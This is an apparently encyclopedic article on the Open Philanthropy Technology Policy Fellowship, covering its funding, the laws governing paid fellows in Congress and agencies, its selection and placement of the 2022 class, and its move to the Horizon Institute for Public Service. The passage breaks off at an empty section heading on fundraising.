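# The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship and the origins of the Horizon Institute for Public Service

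## Why Open Philanthropy paid for policy fellows in Washington

The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship trained people in artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity policy and paid them to work full time in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, opened applications in 2021, and the first 15 fellows started work in the summer of 2022. The people running the program then set up an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took over the fellowship.

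### The funder and its motives

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) put Moskovitz's net worth at nearly $19 billion.

Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In 2021, Open Philanthropy described its work on AI and biosecurity as longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry a great deal about an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, even if the chance is small, because such a catastrophe could prevent or ruin the lives of everyone who would have come later.

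On the application page for the fellowship's first round, Open Philanthropy wrote that AI and biotechnology could profoundly shape society and that managing their long-term effects was one of its top priorities. It expected US government policy to influence how both technologies developed, so it wanted people interested in those effects to get some experience of policy work and find out whether it suited them.

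Open Philanthropy had already spent far more on the same theory than on the fellowship. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, $55 million ahead of the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Bordelon. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 for the whole 2022 cohort, or roughly $190,000 a fellow, including some of the program's running costs.

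### Borrowed experts

It was already common in Washington for universities, scientific societies, think tanks and industry groups to send people to work in congressional offices and pay them while they were there. Open Philanthropy named several such programs as models. One was the Science and Technology Policy Fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), whose alumni directory goes back to 1973. AAAS also helps find offices for fellows chosen and paid by more than 30 partner organizations, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has itself placed fellows in Congress. Another model was TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress and dates from 2015, according to its *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

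Congressional offices want more fellows than the programs can supply. Open Philanthropy told applicants that 100 congressional offices had shown interest in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019, and that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020. These figures are good evidence of demand, though some of that demand is surely for free staff of any kind. According to a Brookings Institution count cited by POGO, House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, while the Senate lost 35. An office that has lost staff and has to follow a technical subject has two reasons to accept a fellow.

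### What the law allows

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to pay fellows in Congress and at federal agencies, and Fortune (2023) repeated the claim four days later. The text of the act supports the claim for agencies, with conditions, but not for Congress.

The act authorizes temporary assignments between federal agencies and state or local governments, universities, and "other organizations". A nonprofit qualifies as an "other organization" if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more.

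The regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* require the agency to certify that the nonprofit qualifies, and the agency, the nonprofit and the assignee to agree in writing before the work begins. The assignee must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position with an eligible organization. Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending on what the host preferred. A fellow on a scholarship grant might not count as holding a career position, so the act may not have covered every fellow at an agency. Open Philanthropy's application page does not mention the act.

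An assignment under the act also doesn't have to cost the outside body anything. When Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House, he used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports. Donors also use this route. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, appears to have supported government fellows through a Federation of American Scientists project that relied on the act among other hiring powers, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

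The act defines a "Federal agency" as an executive agency, a military department, a court, or one of a short list of other bodies. That list includes several parts of the legislative branch, among them the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the bodies already listed. Permission for congressional offices to host staff paid by someone else comes instead from each chamber's own rules.

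The Senate's rules for fellows are in Rule 41 of the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. An office may not use a person full time for more than 90 days in a year unless that person works for the Senate or another part of the government, or agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the pay comes from outside the government and the work lasts more than four weeks, the fellow's supervisor must report who is paying and how much. The supervisor files the report when the fellow starts, at the end of every quarter, and when the fellow leaves.

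Under a quick-reference guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the program must also exist mainly to educate the fellow rather than to get the office's work done. The senator who takes the fellow decides whether it does. Fellows who earned $132,552 or more in 2021 also had to disclose their personal finances. The standard stipend for congressional fellows in the second round, $105,000 according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, would have been below that threshold.

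The Senate Ethics Manual, as quoted by POGO, keeps fellows away from "issues related to the interest of the individual company or industry" that funds them. It also makes the senator responsible for monitoring the fellow's work, as an earlier POGO investigation noted. The rule is evidently aimed at businesses. Open Philanthropy was a philanthropic funder that wanted the government to take particular risks seriously, and the wording leaves it unclear whether such a policy interest counts. Much of the later argument over conflicts of interest depends on this question.

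House Rule 24 prohibits "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget, and the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) extends the ban to donated labor. The reasoning dates to 1977, when a House commission concluded that private corporations and other outsiders should not pay for the House's official business and called for a "wall" between official and unofficial funds, as the House Ethics Committee recalled in a 1990 letter to members.

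Fellowships are allowed as an exception. The program must primarily benefit the fellow's education and must not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". No congressional office may help run it, and members may not raise money for a program that places fellows with them, although they can choose which fellows they take. A fellow's duties should not bring the sponsor "any direct or indirect benefit" beyond what the fellow learns.

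In one of the manual's examples, a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her may spend a year with the Science Committee, provided that she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The Ethics Committee's formal definition of a fellow describes someone like her, a mid-career person who still draws their usual salary from an employer. A recipient of an Open Philanthropy scholarship grant would not match it. But another example approves a visiting fellow who lives on a stipend from an educational program, so the Ethics Committee does not seem to require offices to follow the definition strictly.

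Tim Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee that the House had no disclosure system for fellows and kept no records on them, so nobody could say how many there were or who paid them. The Senate required disclosure forms, but many fellows never filed them. POGO checked AAAS's alumni directory against the Senate's public files and found both required forms for only 30 percent of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018.

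Even a complete form may not name the original donor. Stretton described a fellow who named AAAS as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, and POGO found no rule that requires a fellowship program to reveal its own funders. If POGO is right, a Senate fellow whom Open Philanthropy paid through a partner organization could have named only the partner.

### A recruiter's problem

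The idea for the fellowship came from Remco Zwetsloot. After a doctorate in political science, he worked for a few months as a contractor at the AI company OpenAI, then joined the team that launched CSET. At CSET he led research on the AI workforce, including how the government could get more scientists and engineers. He was also helping to recruit CSET's staff and kept running into the same difficulty, which he described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

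Many applicants knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, which solved CSET's problem but left the technical applicants without a way into policy. Zwetsloot tried to advise them and make introductions, but he found very few programs to send them to, and he said this "was the genesis."

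Zwetsloot already knew Open Philanthropy's staff a little because it was CSET's main funder, and they agreed to back a fellowship on a trial basis. He had never run a nonprofit and had no tax-exempt organization that could receive a grant, so Open Philanthropy housed the project while he ran it, independently by his account. The plan was to move it to a separate organization later. He also had other work. In October 2021, a few weeks after applications for the first round closed, the Center for Strategic and International Studies announced that he was joining it from CSET to study the technology workforce, among other subjects (CSIS, 2021).

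Zwetsloot gave this account in late 2023, when reporters were asking about Open Philanthropy's influence and he had good reason to emphasize the government's needs. Still, it fits what Open Philanthropy said at the start. When asked in 2021 whether the fellowship would continue, Open Philanthropy said it expected to fund more programs like it and that the most likely obstacle was a shortage of people to run them. It needed people who knew both the Washington policy world and its own priorities, and Zwetsloot was one of the few who did.

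### What Open Philanthropy said it wanted

Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship in the summer of 2021. It saw too few people in Washington pursuing its priorities, and it wanted to enlarge the community working where US policy met its longtermist work, especially on AI and biosecurity. Zwetsloot had started instead from the government's shortage of technical knowledge. A single program could serve both purposes. A biologist who cared about pandemics and went to work at a federal agency, for example, would count as a success on either view. A first-rate engineer with no interest in the long-term future would also fill the government's gap, but would do less for Open Philanthropy's community.

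Luke Muehlhauser, the program officer responsible for the fellowship, took applicants' questions about Open Philanthropy's vision and decisions, while the project team that ran the program answered many of the others. The program focused on the United States because Open Philanthropy thought the US government was especially important to its work. It expected much of the program's value to come from fellows who later spent part of their careers in that government. It left open the possibility of a similar program abroad, most likely in the United Kingdom.

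Open Philanthropy defined success loosely. It hoped that some fellows would stay in policy, either in government or at other organizations in Washington, and promised them introductions and coaching to help them find jobs. It expected others to discover that government did not suit them, and it did not regard those as failures. They might go to a technology company or an effective altruist organization to work on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Having seen how policy gets made, they would do that work better.

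Open Philanthropy also hoped the fellowship would produce "translators", people who could move between effective altruists and everyone else, between researchers and officials, or between technical and non-technical colleagues. It thought longtermist policy work had too few of them, and it considered changing employers every few years an excellent way to become one. This goal is hard to test because almost any career after the fellowship could be said to meet it. The share of fellows who stayed in government would be a much stricter measure, but Open Philanthropy set no target for it.

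One prospective applicant asked how the fellowship differed from the programs run by AAAS and TechCongress. Open Philanthropy expected to offer fellows similar training, help finding a placement and social life among the cohort, and it was considering mostly the same government offices. It also planned to place fellows in think tanks, which the other two did not. The larger difference was in selection. Like the other programs, Open Philanthropy would look for aptitude for policy work, but it was especially keen on applicants who shared its concern with the long-term consequences of a small number of technologies.

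## How the fellowship selected, trained and placed its first fellows

Applications for the first round closed on September 15, 2021, and Open Philanthropy planned to choose finalists by the end of the year. Finalists went through several weeks of training in how policy gets made, and became fellows only if they then persuaded a host organization to take them. Open Philanthropy kept this sequence for the second round in 2022 but published more detail, including the pay, which it had left vague the first time.

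### Choosing the finalists

Open Philanthropy set out its criteria in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It wanted applicants with the right level of seniority, "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", evidence of "fit" for policy work, and some expertise or experience relevant to emerging technology.

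Fit mostly meant having the right temperament for policy work, which involves a lot of writing, talking and networking with very different groups. Fellows would also have to collaborate with people who disagreed with them. Open Philanthropy expected to weigh these qualities more heavily than knowledge. It reasoned that it could easily teach someone how congressional committees or federal agencies divide up their work, but that personality and communication skills are harder to change. Prior policy experience counted mainly as a sign that the applicant suited the work.

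The standard for expertise was fairly loose. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it takes less to count as having "technology expertise" in Washington than in San Francisco, and that someone from health technology could usually present their experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity without having built a machine learning system. For a junior fellow, a few relevant classes or a term paper might be enough. Junior fellows were supposed to have a degree, mainly because host organizations cared about credentials. The program team said on the forum that it was willing to ask think tanks whether they would consider a promising candidate without a degree.

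First-round applicants had to submit a short CV, a transcript if they had less than five years of work experience, and three pieces of writing. In a personal statement of up to 700 words, they explained what they wanted from the fellowship, why they were a good fit, and what interest or experience they had in policy. In a 500-word essay, they proposed one specific policy on AI, biosecurity or a related technology that the US government should pursue today. In a 200-word statement of motivation, they described how their interests and plans "align with Open Philanthropy's goals related to societal impacts of technology". Think tank applicants also sent a writing sample of up to five pages.

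The motivation prompt tested the first criterion directly, though it did not mention longtermism or effective altruism. An applicant who worried about pandemics for ordinary public health reasons could have answered it honestly. It is unclear how Open Philanthropy would have scored that answer, because it never explained how much alignment was "sufficient".

For the second round, *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) changed the first selection criterion to alignment with Open Philanthropy's "priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" and dropped the word "longtermist". Short questions about motivations and experiences replaced the personal statement and the statement of motivation. The new wording was easier for outsiders to accept, but it may not have changed whom Open Philanthropy chose, because its priorities in those fields still came largely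 from longtermism.

Outside advisers, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, helped evaluate applicants in both rounds, and applicants had to agree to share their applications with them. In the first round, Open Philanthropy promised to use applications only for selection and to let successful applicants review and update anything it shared with prospective hosts. A Senate office would therefore not automatically have seen what a fellow had written about Open Philanthropy's goals. The second-round page did not repeat this promise.

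### Who could apply

Open Philanthropy could not sponsor work visas, so most people outside the United States could not join. Permanent residents could apply, but they had fewer hosts to choose from. Think tanks were the easiest placement for non-citizens. Congressional offices could legally accept permanent residents and even some people on temporary visas, although individual offices might prefer citizens. Many federal jobs require a security clearance, which is hard for non-citizens to get, and the program team warned that agencies were generally hesitant to take them.

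These limits came partly from the hosts and partly from Open Philanthropy's own aims. In the *AMA*, an "ask me anything" session on the forum in August 2021, Open Philanthropy explained that many of the most influential US government jobs require citizenship. It hoped fellows would go on to such jobs, so it mainly wanted people who were citizens or could plausibly become citizens.

The second-round rules also explicitly allowed foreign students to apply for think tank placements if they would be in their first year of Optional Practical Training, which lets graduates of American universities work for a limited time on a student visa. The 2022 announcement at first left out the eligibility rules. A reader complained that the rules probably excluded most people opening the post, and Open Philanthropy added a line about them in August, apparently in response.

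### Training

Finalists headed to agencies and think tanks trained part time and mostly online, so they could keep a job or finish a degree. In the first round, Open Philanthropy planned eight weeks of readings, talks and interactive sessions at around seven hours a week, plus a weekend together in Washington. For the second round, it lengthened the course to ten weeks at seven to ten hours a week, with two or three evening sessions, and added an online weekend near the start. Excluding the weekends, the course grew from about 56 hours to between 70 and 100.

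The training covered writing, communication and analysis for policy work, along with the institutions and people that make policy. It also helped finalists prepare for the job search by working out which offices might suit them. The course could give someone with the right temperament enough background to get through an interview and be useful in the job, though it was too short to turn an engineer into an experienced policy adviser. This is probably why Open Philanthropy put so much weight on temperament when it chose finalists.

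Finalists for congressional placements had a more demanding schedule. They trained full time in Washington for three weeks with a partner institution, and had to leave their jobs and move before any office had agreed to take them. To make up for this, the program paid them from the first day of training. Open Philanthropy couldn't promise them a placement either, but it said the partner had placed all of the dozens of people it had trained.

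Open Philanthropy did not name the partner. TechCongress, one of the programs it used as a model, is an obvious candidate. TechCongress's lists of its 2022 classes don't include either of Open Philanthropy's two Senate fellows, but it might not list people it only helped to train.

Under the first-round timetable, congressional fellows were to train in January 2022 and start work in February, with June training as a less favored option. Open Philanthropy later announced that the whole class was starting placements that summer, so the two Senate fellows may have trained in June.

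### Finding a host

After the training, agency and think tank finalists had two months to find a host, and could do most of this from home. Program staff discussed possible hosts with each finalist and introduced them to people who worked there or used to. They also commented on writing samples and coached finalists for interviews. Once a finalist had a shortlist, the staff put them in touch with hiring managers and helped with the host's paperwork. Congressional finalists did the same in three weeks, with interviews in person where possible, and continued to be paid while they looked.

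Finalists were ultimately responsible for finding a placement, and anyone without an offer when the time ran out had to leave the program. Open Philanthropy reported that all 15 finalists in the first round secured a placement.

This is a good result but a weak test of the matching, because the hosts got a full-time worker paid by someone else, and Open Philanthropy had talked to prospective hosts before it opened applications. One finalist, Krystal Jackson, also joined CSET's CyberAI project, where she had already been a fellow.

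### Terms and pay

Junior fellows began with six months at a think tank, and everyone else with a year. They could double that time if the host, the fellow and Open Philanthropy all agreed, so Open Philanthropy had a say in whether a fellow stayed on in a Senate office or a federal agency.

While they worked, fellows had mentors and career support, and the class met regularly, sometimes with senior policy figures. Open Philanthropy wanted these meetings to build a community and teach fellows about other parts of government.

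For the second round, Open Philanthropy set standard stipends, presumably annual, of $105,000 for fellows in all three tracks and $70,000 for junior fellows, and would consider more in individual cases. It added $15,000 a year toward health care, $3,000 for anyone who had to move to Washington, and up to $3,000 a year for professional development.

The first fellows may have earned a different amount. The 2021 application page offered only "competitive" pay, which might vary with placement type and the fellow's experience, and money for the same kinds of benefits.

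### The class of 2022

Open Philanthropy announced its 15 fellows with short biographies. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies, two to the Senate and none to the House.

| Host organization | Track | Fellows and field |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | Think tank | Joseph Keller (AI); Siddarth Srinivasan (AI) |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Think tank | Matt O'Shaughnessy (AI); Hadrien Pouget (AI, junior) |
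| Center for Democracy and Technology | Think tank | Michael Yang (AI, junior) |
| Center for Health Security | Think tank | Aurelia Attal-Juncqua (biosecurity); Jassi Pannu (biosecurity) |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Think tank | Krystal Jackson (AI, junior) |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | Think tank | Di Cooke (AI) |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Think tank | Shayna Korol (biosecurity, junior) |
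| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Executive branch | Lisa Einstein (AI) |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Executive branch | Katarina Watney (biosecurity) |
| Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Executive branch | Jess Rogers (biosecurity) |
| Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science | Congress | Julia Pan (AI) |
| Senator Martin Heinrich | Congress | Max Katz (AI) |

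The program hoped to lead people into government careers, but only a third of the class went into government, partly because the four junior fellows could only go to think tanks. The other 11 split almost evenly, with five going into government and six to think tanks.

Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to have no policy experience, but at least half a dozen of these fellows already had some. Keller had been a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association and, before that, a fellow in the AAAS program that Open Philanthropy was imitating. Rogers, an international lawyer, had worked on nonproliferation at the State Department and at a national laboratory. Watney had run biological and chemical threat reduction projects as a contractor for the Defense and State departments. The fellowship may still have moved these people into better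 positions.

Others much more closely resembled the technical applicants whom Remco Zwetsloot, the fellowship's founder, had struggled to help at CSET. Srinivasan was finishing a computer science doctorate at the University of Washington, with research on quantum information and machine learning, when he joined the economics program at Brookings. Yang had studied algorithmic fairness as a doctoral student and worked on ethical AI at the software company Salesforce before joining a project on equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

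The biographies don't make clear how strictly Open Philanthropy applied its longtermist criterion. Three fellows had worked at research groups concerned with the long-term future or with threats to human survival: Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Most of the others had no obvious connection of this kind. Several, including Yang, worked on fairness, human rights or consumer protection, issues that critics often accuse longtermism of neglecting. They may still have written persuasive statements about the long-term effects of technology.

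### Lisa Einstein at CISA

Einstein has had the most prominent later career on the public record. She came to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids, from Stanford, where she had studied for master's degrees in computer science and international policy and led a research team for H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser. Before that, she had taught physics in Guinea with the Peace Corps and danced professionally.

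In August 2024, CISA named Einstein its first chief AI officer. She had been executive director of the agency's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee since 2022 and its senior adviser for AI since 2023. During that time, she led the writing and implementation of CISA's AI Roadmap, according to Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*. The roadmap was a plan for using AI in the agency's cyber defense, securing AI systems against attack, and protecting infrastructure from people who misuse AI.

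This was close to an ideal outcome for Open Philanthropy, as a fellow with technical training stayed in government and ended up in charge of AI at an agency relevant to its priorities. The fellowship deserves some of the credit, since it paid for her first placement there. It is impossible to say how much, because someone with her record might well have reached CISA by another route. The agency's announcement did not mention the fellowship.

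Einstein resigned from CISA in February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass layoffs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). CISA still classed her as a probationary employee. She turned down an offer of deferred resignation before leaving voluntarily, according to a person familiar with the matter. Her team had been about to hire roughly five more people, but the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze prevented it. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that more than a year later, CISA had still not replaced her and had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025.

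### Max Katz in the Senate

Katz had a doctorate in physics and worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers for research. The fellowship placed him with Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. He supported the office's work on technology and energy, as well as the Senate AI Caucus, a bipartisan group that Heinrich and the Republican Rob Portman formed in 2019. According to Heinrich's office (*Artificial Intelligence Caucus*), the caucus regularly discusses AI with senators and their staff and tries to develop policy that balances the technology's risks and rewards.

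Katz was therefore in a position to inform more than one senator. Heinrich took on at least one other outside technologist that year, Julie Lin, whom TechCongress lists in his office as part of its June 2022 class. Heinrich evidently wanted this kind of help, and he had been working on AI policy for years before Open Philanthropy paid for any of that help.

### Two fellows at Carnegie

O'Shaughnessy joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2022, according to his CV, after a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech's Center for Machine Learning. He studied how AI affects democracy, inequality and human rights (Carnegie Endowment, *Matt O'Shaughnessy*). He later became an AI policy fellow in the State Department's human rights bureau and a member of three OECD expert groups, on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on data and privacy (OECD's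 *Matthew O'Shaughnessy* lists all three groups). His path from a doctorate to a think tank and then to government is roughly the one Open Philanthropy had in mind for technical people.

Pouget joined the same Carnegie program as a junior fellow after earning a computer science degree at Oxford and completing a master's course in technology policy at Cambridge. He later became an associate fellow there. His work focused on the European Union's AI Act and the technical standards that accompany it, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Hadrien Pouget*. These standards turn the act's broad requirements into specifications that engineers can follow.

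While at Carnegie, Pouget also put together the first version of an online guide to how European bodies write these standards. Two other specialists revised it in 2025, which suggests that people still found it useful, and it remains available as *Standard Setting* (2022), by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg. Pouget's best-documented work concerns European law, a slightly odd success for a program that chose Washington because of the importance of the US government.

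Both men have since left Carnegie. They and Einstein are not typical of the fellows, because those who stayed in public roles are likely to be the ones whose later work is easiest to trace.

### What the class cost

Open Philanthropy granted $2,869,940 for the class of 2022, or about $191,000 per fellow. Stipends and benefits for the initial placements would account for only a little over half of the grant.

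If the first class had the same terms as the second, a full fellow would have cost up to $126,000 for a year, counting the $105,000 stipend, $15,000 for health care, and $3,000 each for moving and professional development. A junior fellow would have cost up to $47,000 for six months, counting the full moving allowance and half of the annual junior stipend, health care and professional development amounts. Eleven full fellows and four junior fellows would together have cost up to $1,574,000, or about $105,000 each on average. At that maximum, about $1.3 million of the grant, or $86,000 per fellow, would have been left over.

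Part of the remainder went to "other costs of implementing the program", which Open Philanthropy did not break down. These presumably covered staff time, the training and the weekend in Washington. Open Philanthropy made grants to some host organizations as well as to individual fellows. The grants to hosts may have been another way to pay the fellows, since Open Philanthropy had planned to route some salaries through think tanks, but a think tank may also have charged for overheads.

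Second terms could account for much of the rest. The grant could have paid for many renewals, but not all of them. If every fellow had stayed for the maximum time, stipends and benefits alone would have come to about $3.1 million, more than the whole grant.

Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give much of their money, dates the award to January 2022, when the finalists were just beginning their training. The total may therefore be closer to what Open Philanthropy budgeted than to what it spent. $191,000 is a reasonable estimate of what it set aside to find, train and support each fellow, but not of what any fellow earned.

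## How the program became the Horizon Institute for Public Service

Open Philanthropy had agreed to house the fellowship only as a trial. Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he concluded after the first round that there was enough demand from host organizations, and enough talent, to justify a permanent program. He and Joan Gass founded Horizon as an independent nonprofit in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Zwetsloot became executive director and Gass managing director.

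### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

Zwetsloot had no organization of his own during the first round, so the fellows' money came from Open Philanthropy's side. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, a tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, lists payments under the fellowship's name to at least 11 of the 15 fellows in that round. The payments totaled $927,083 and ranged from $39,525 for Shayna Korol, a junior fellow, to $118,265 for Siddarth Srinivasan. The list includes both Senate fellows, Max Katz and Julia Pan, so at least some of their pay came directly from Good Ventures rather than through a partner organization.

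The same return lists a $35,000 "research scholarship" for Zwetsloot. The scholarship may have paid for his work on the fellowship, though the entry doesn't mention the program. The terms on which the rest of his team worked are also unclear.

The second round began under Open Philanthropy's name, with applications due September 15, 2022. Open Philanthropy still expected to have a say in whether fellows could renew their placements, but Horizon selected the fellows. Horizon's first tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, describes its main activity in 2022 as screening and reviewing applications for "its flagship fellowship program".

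The exact date of the change is unclear, but the founders' pay gives a rough one. Horizon paid Zwetsloot and Gass $33,750 each in 2022, according to the return reproduced by Civic Intelligence, and $135,692 each in 2023, according to Charity Navigator. The first figure is about a quarter of the second, which suggests they joined the payroll around October 2022. 501c3lookup's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* dates the organization to September. Horizon therefore probably took over within a few weeks of the deadline, in time to choose the finalists and train them in early 2023.

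Horizon announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work that summer, in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The size of this class is also unclear. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements in all in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation for donors. The evaluation cites a November 2023 article and refers to Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so it probably appeared before late January 2025. Subtracting the first 15 fellows leaves at least 35, who could be the 2023 class alone or the 2023 and 2024 classes together.

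### What changed and what stayed

Horizon kept most of the program's design. Fellows still train, find a host and then work there full time, choosing between the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. The terms for the 2026 class, set out in Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, are close to those of the second round.

| | Second round, as advertised in 2022 | 2026 class, as advertised in 2025 |
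|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $105,000; $70,000 for junior fellows | $113,000; $75,000 for junior fellows |
| Health care support | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Moving and professional development | Up to $3,000 for each | Up to $3,000 for each |
| First term | 12 months; 6 for junior fellows | 12 months; 6 for junior fellows |
| Training | Ten weeks part time; three weeks full time for Congress | January to March, part time, for all tracks |
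| Application | Written answers, an essay and, for think tanks, a writing sample | Written questions, interviews and short paid work tests |

Pay rose by 7 or 8 percent in three years, less than inflation. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he did not want low pay to put people off, but that paying too much would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The change in training matters most to congressional fellows, who no longer have to leave their jobs and move to Washington before they have an offer.

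Horizon also took over paying the fellows, while their host organizations supervise and direct their work. Not all of the fellows were Horizon employees. Horizon had only 11 employees in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and it made "fellowship grants" of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress. Some fellows were probably on those organizations' payrolls. The TechCongress grant also makes it more likely that TechCongress was the unnamed partner that trained Open Philanthropy's congressional finalists.

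A new board became responsible for the program. Its first members were the two founders and Helen Toner of CSET, the think tank where Zwetsloot had the idea for the fellowship. Toner left in November 2023. The return for that year also lists John Wentzel and Nick Allardice as directors, and Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who was US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, as a board member.

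The published selection criteria changed the most. In both of its rounds, Open Philanthropy asked for alignment with its priorities. For the 2026 class, Horizon wanted people who were "passionate about making a difference" and had expertise in an emerging technology, without asking them to share a funder's priorities.

The new wording is much easier for an applicant with no interest in longtermism. It is harder to know whether Horizon chooses different people, because it doesn't publish how it scores applications. It also continued to recruit from some of the same communities. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* advertised the 2025 class on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

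### The launch money

Horizon received $11,937,990 in contributions in 2022 and spent $222,005, so it began 2023 with about $11.8 million in the bank. Grantable, a database of grants compiled from tax filings, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures for general support and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. These two amounts add up to exactly Horizon's 2022 contributions.

Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, almost certainly because Good Ventures' tax year ended in June 2023. Horizon's tax return supports the earlier date. Under the tax test for broad public support, a private donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Horizon reported $11,599,230 in gifts above that limit. Adding the 2 percent, or $238,760, gives $11,837,990, exactly what Good Ventures gave. Good Ventures therefore supplied 99 percent of the money Horizon started with.

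Grantable also lists $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, with "Education" as the purpose. This amount is too large to fit within Horizon's accounts for 2022, and it exceeds the total contributions Horizon reported for 2023, which were $3,930,916. The accounts therefore don't support adding it to the Good Ventures grant and concluding that Horizon started with more than $18 million.

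The problem persists over a longer period. The grants Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024 total $30.1 million, while Horizon's entire revenue for those years, including investment income, was $29.4 million. The filings may date some grants differently, or some of the money may appear twice. Until someone reconciles the figures, Horizon's own figure of $11.9 million is the better estimate of its launch funding.

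Zwetsloot called Open Philanthropy's funding "launch grants" that gave Horizon some runway, and said Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Amado foundation gave $10,000 in 2023 and $15,000 in 2024, so it did little to reduce Horizon's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Grantable does not list the Lonsdale fund, perhaps because the fund's money went through another organization.

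### Donors behind other donors

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds, and a grant this large to a Washington nonprofit probably came from one of them. With such a fund, a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, gets the tax deduction immediately, and can recommend grants from the fund even years later.

The money legally belongs to the sponsor once the donor hands it over, so the sponsor's tax return lists the recipient and amount of each grant but not the person who recommended it. The public version of Horizon's return withholds contributors' names. Outsiders can therefore identify only the sponsor, though Horizon may know who was behind a gift.

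By 2024, most of Horizon's known funding came through donor-advised funds. Grantable lists $7,527,232 that year from the National Philanthropic Trust, $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from Daffy, all of which sponsor such funds. They account for 97 percent of the 2024 grants it lists. The stated purposes give little detail, and the largest grant's is only "health".

The donors who can be identified gave far less. The Guardian of Angels Foundation gave $125,000 and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation $75,000. Another $104,741 came from Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organization that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

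Good Ventures does not appear among the 2024 donors. Horizon may have found new supporters, as Zwetsloot had said it needed to. But Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, or anyone else, could have given through a donor-advised fund without being named in the filings, so the filings don't establish how much Horizon still depended on the people who paid for its launch.

### The fundraising policy

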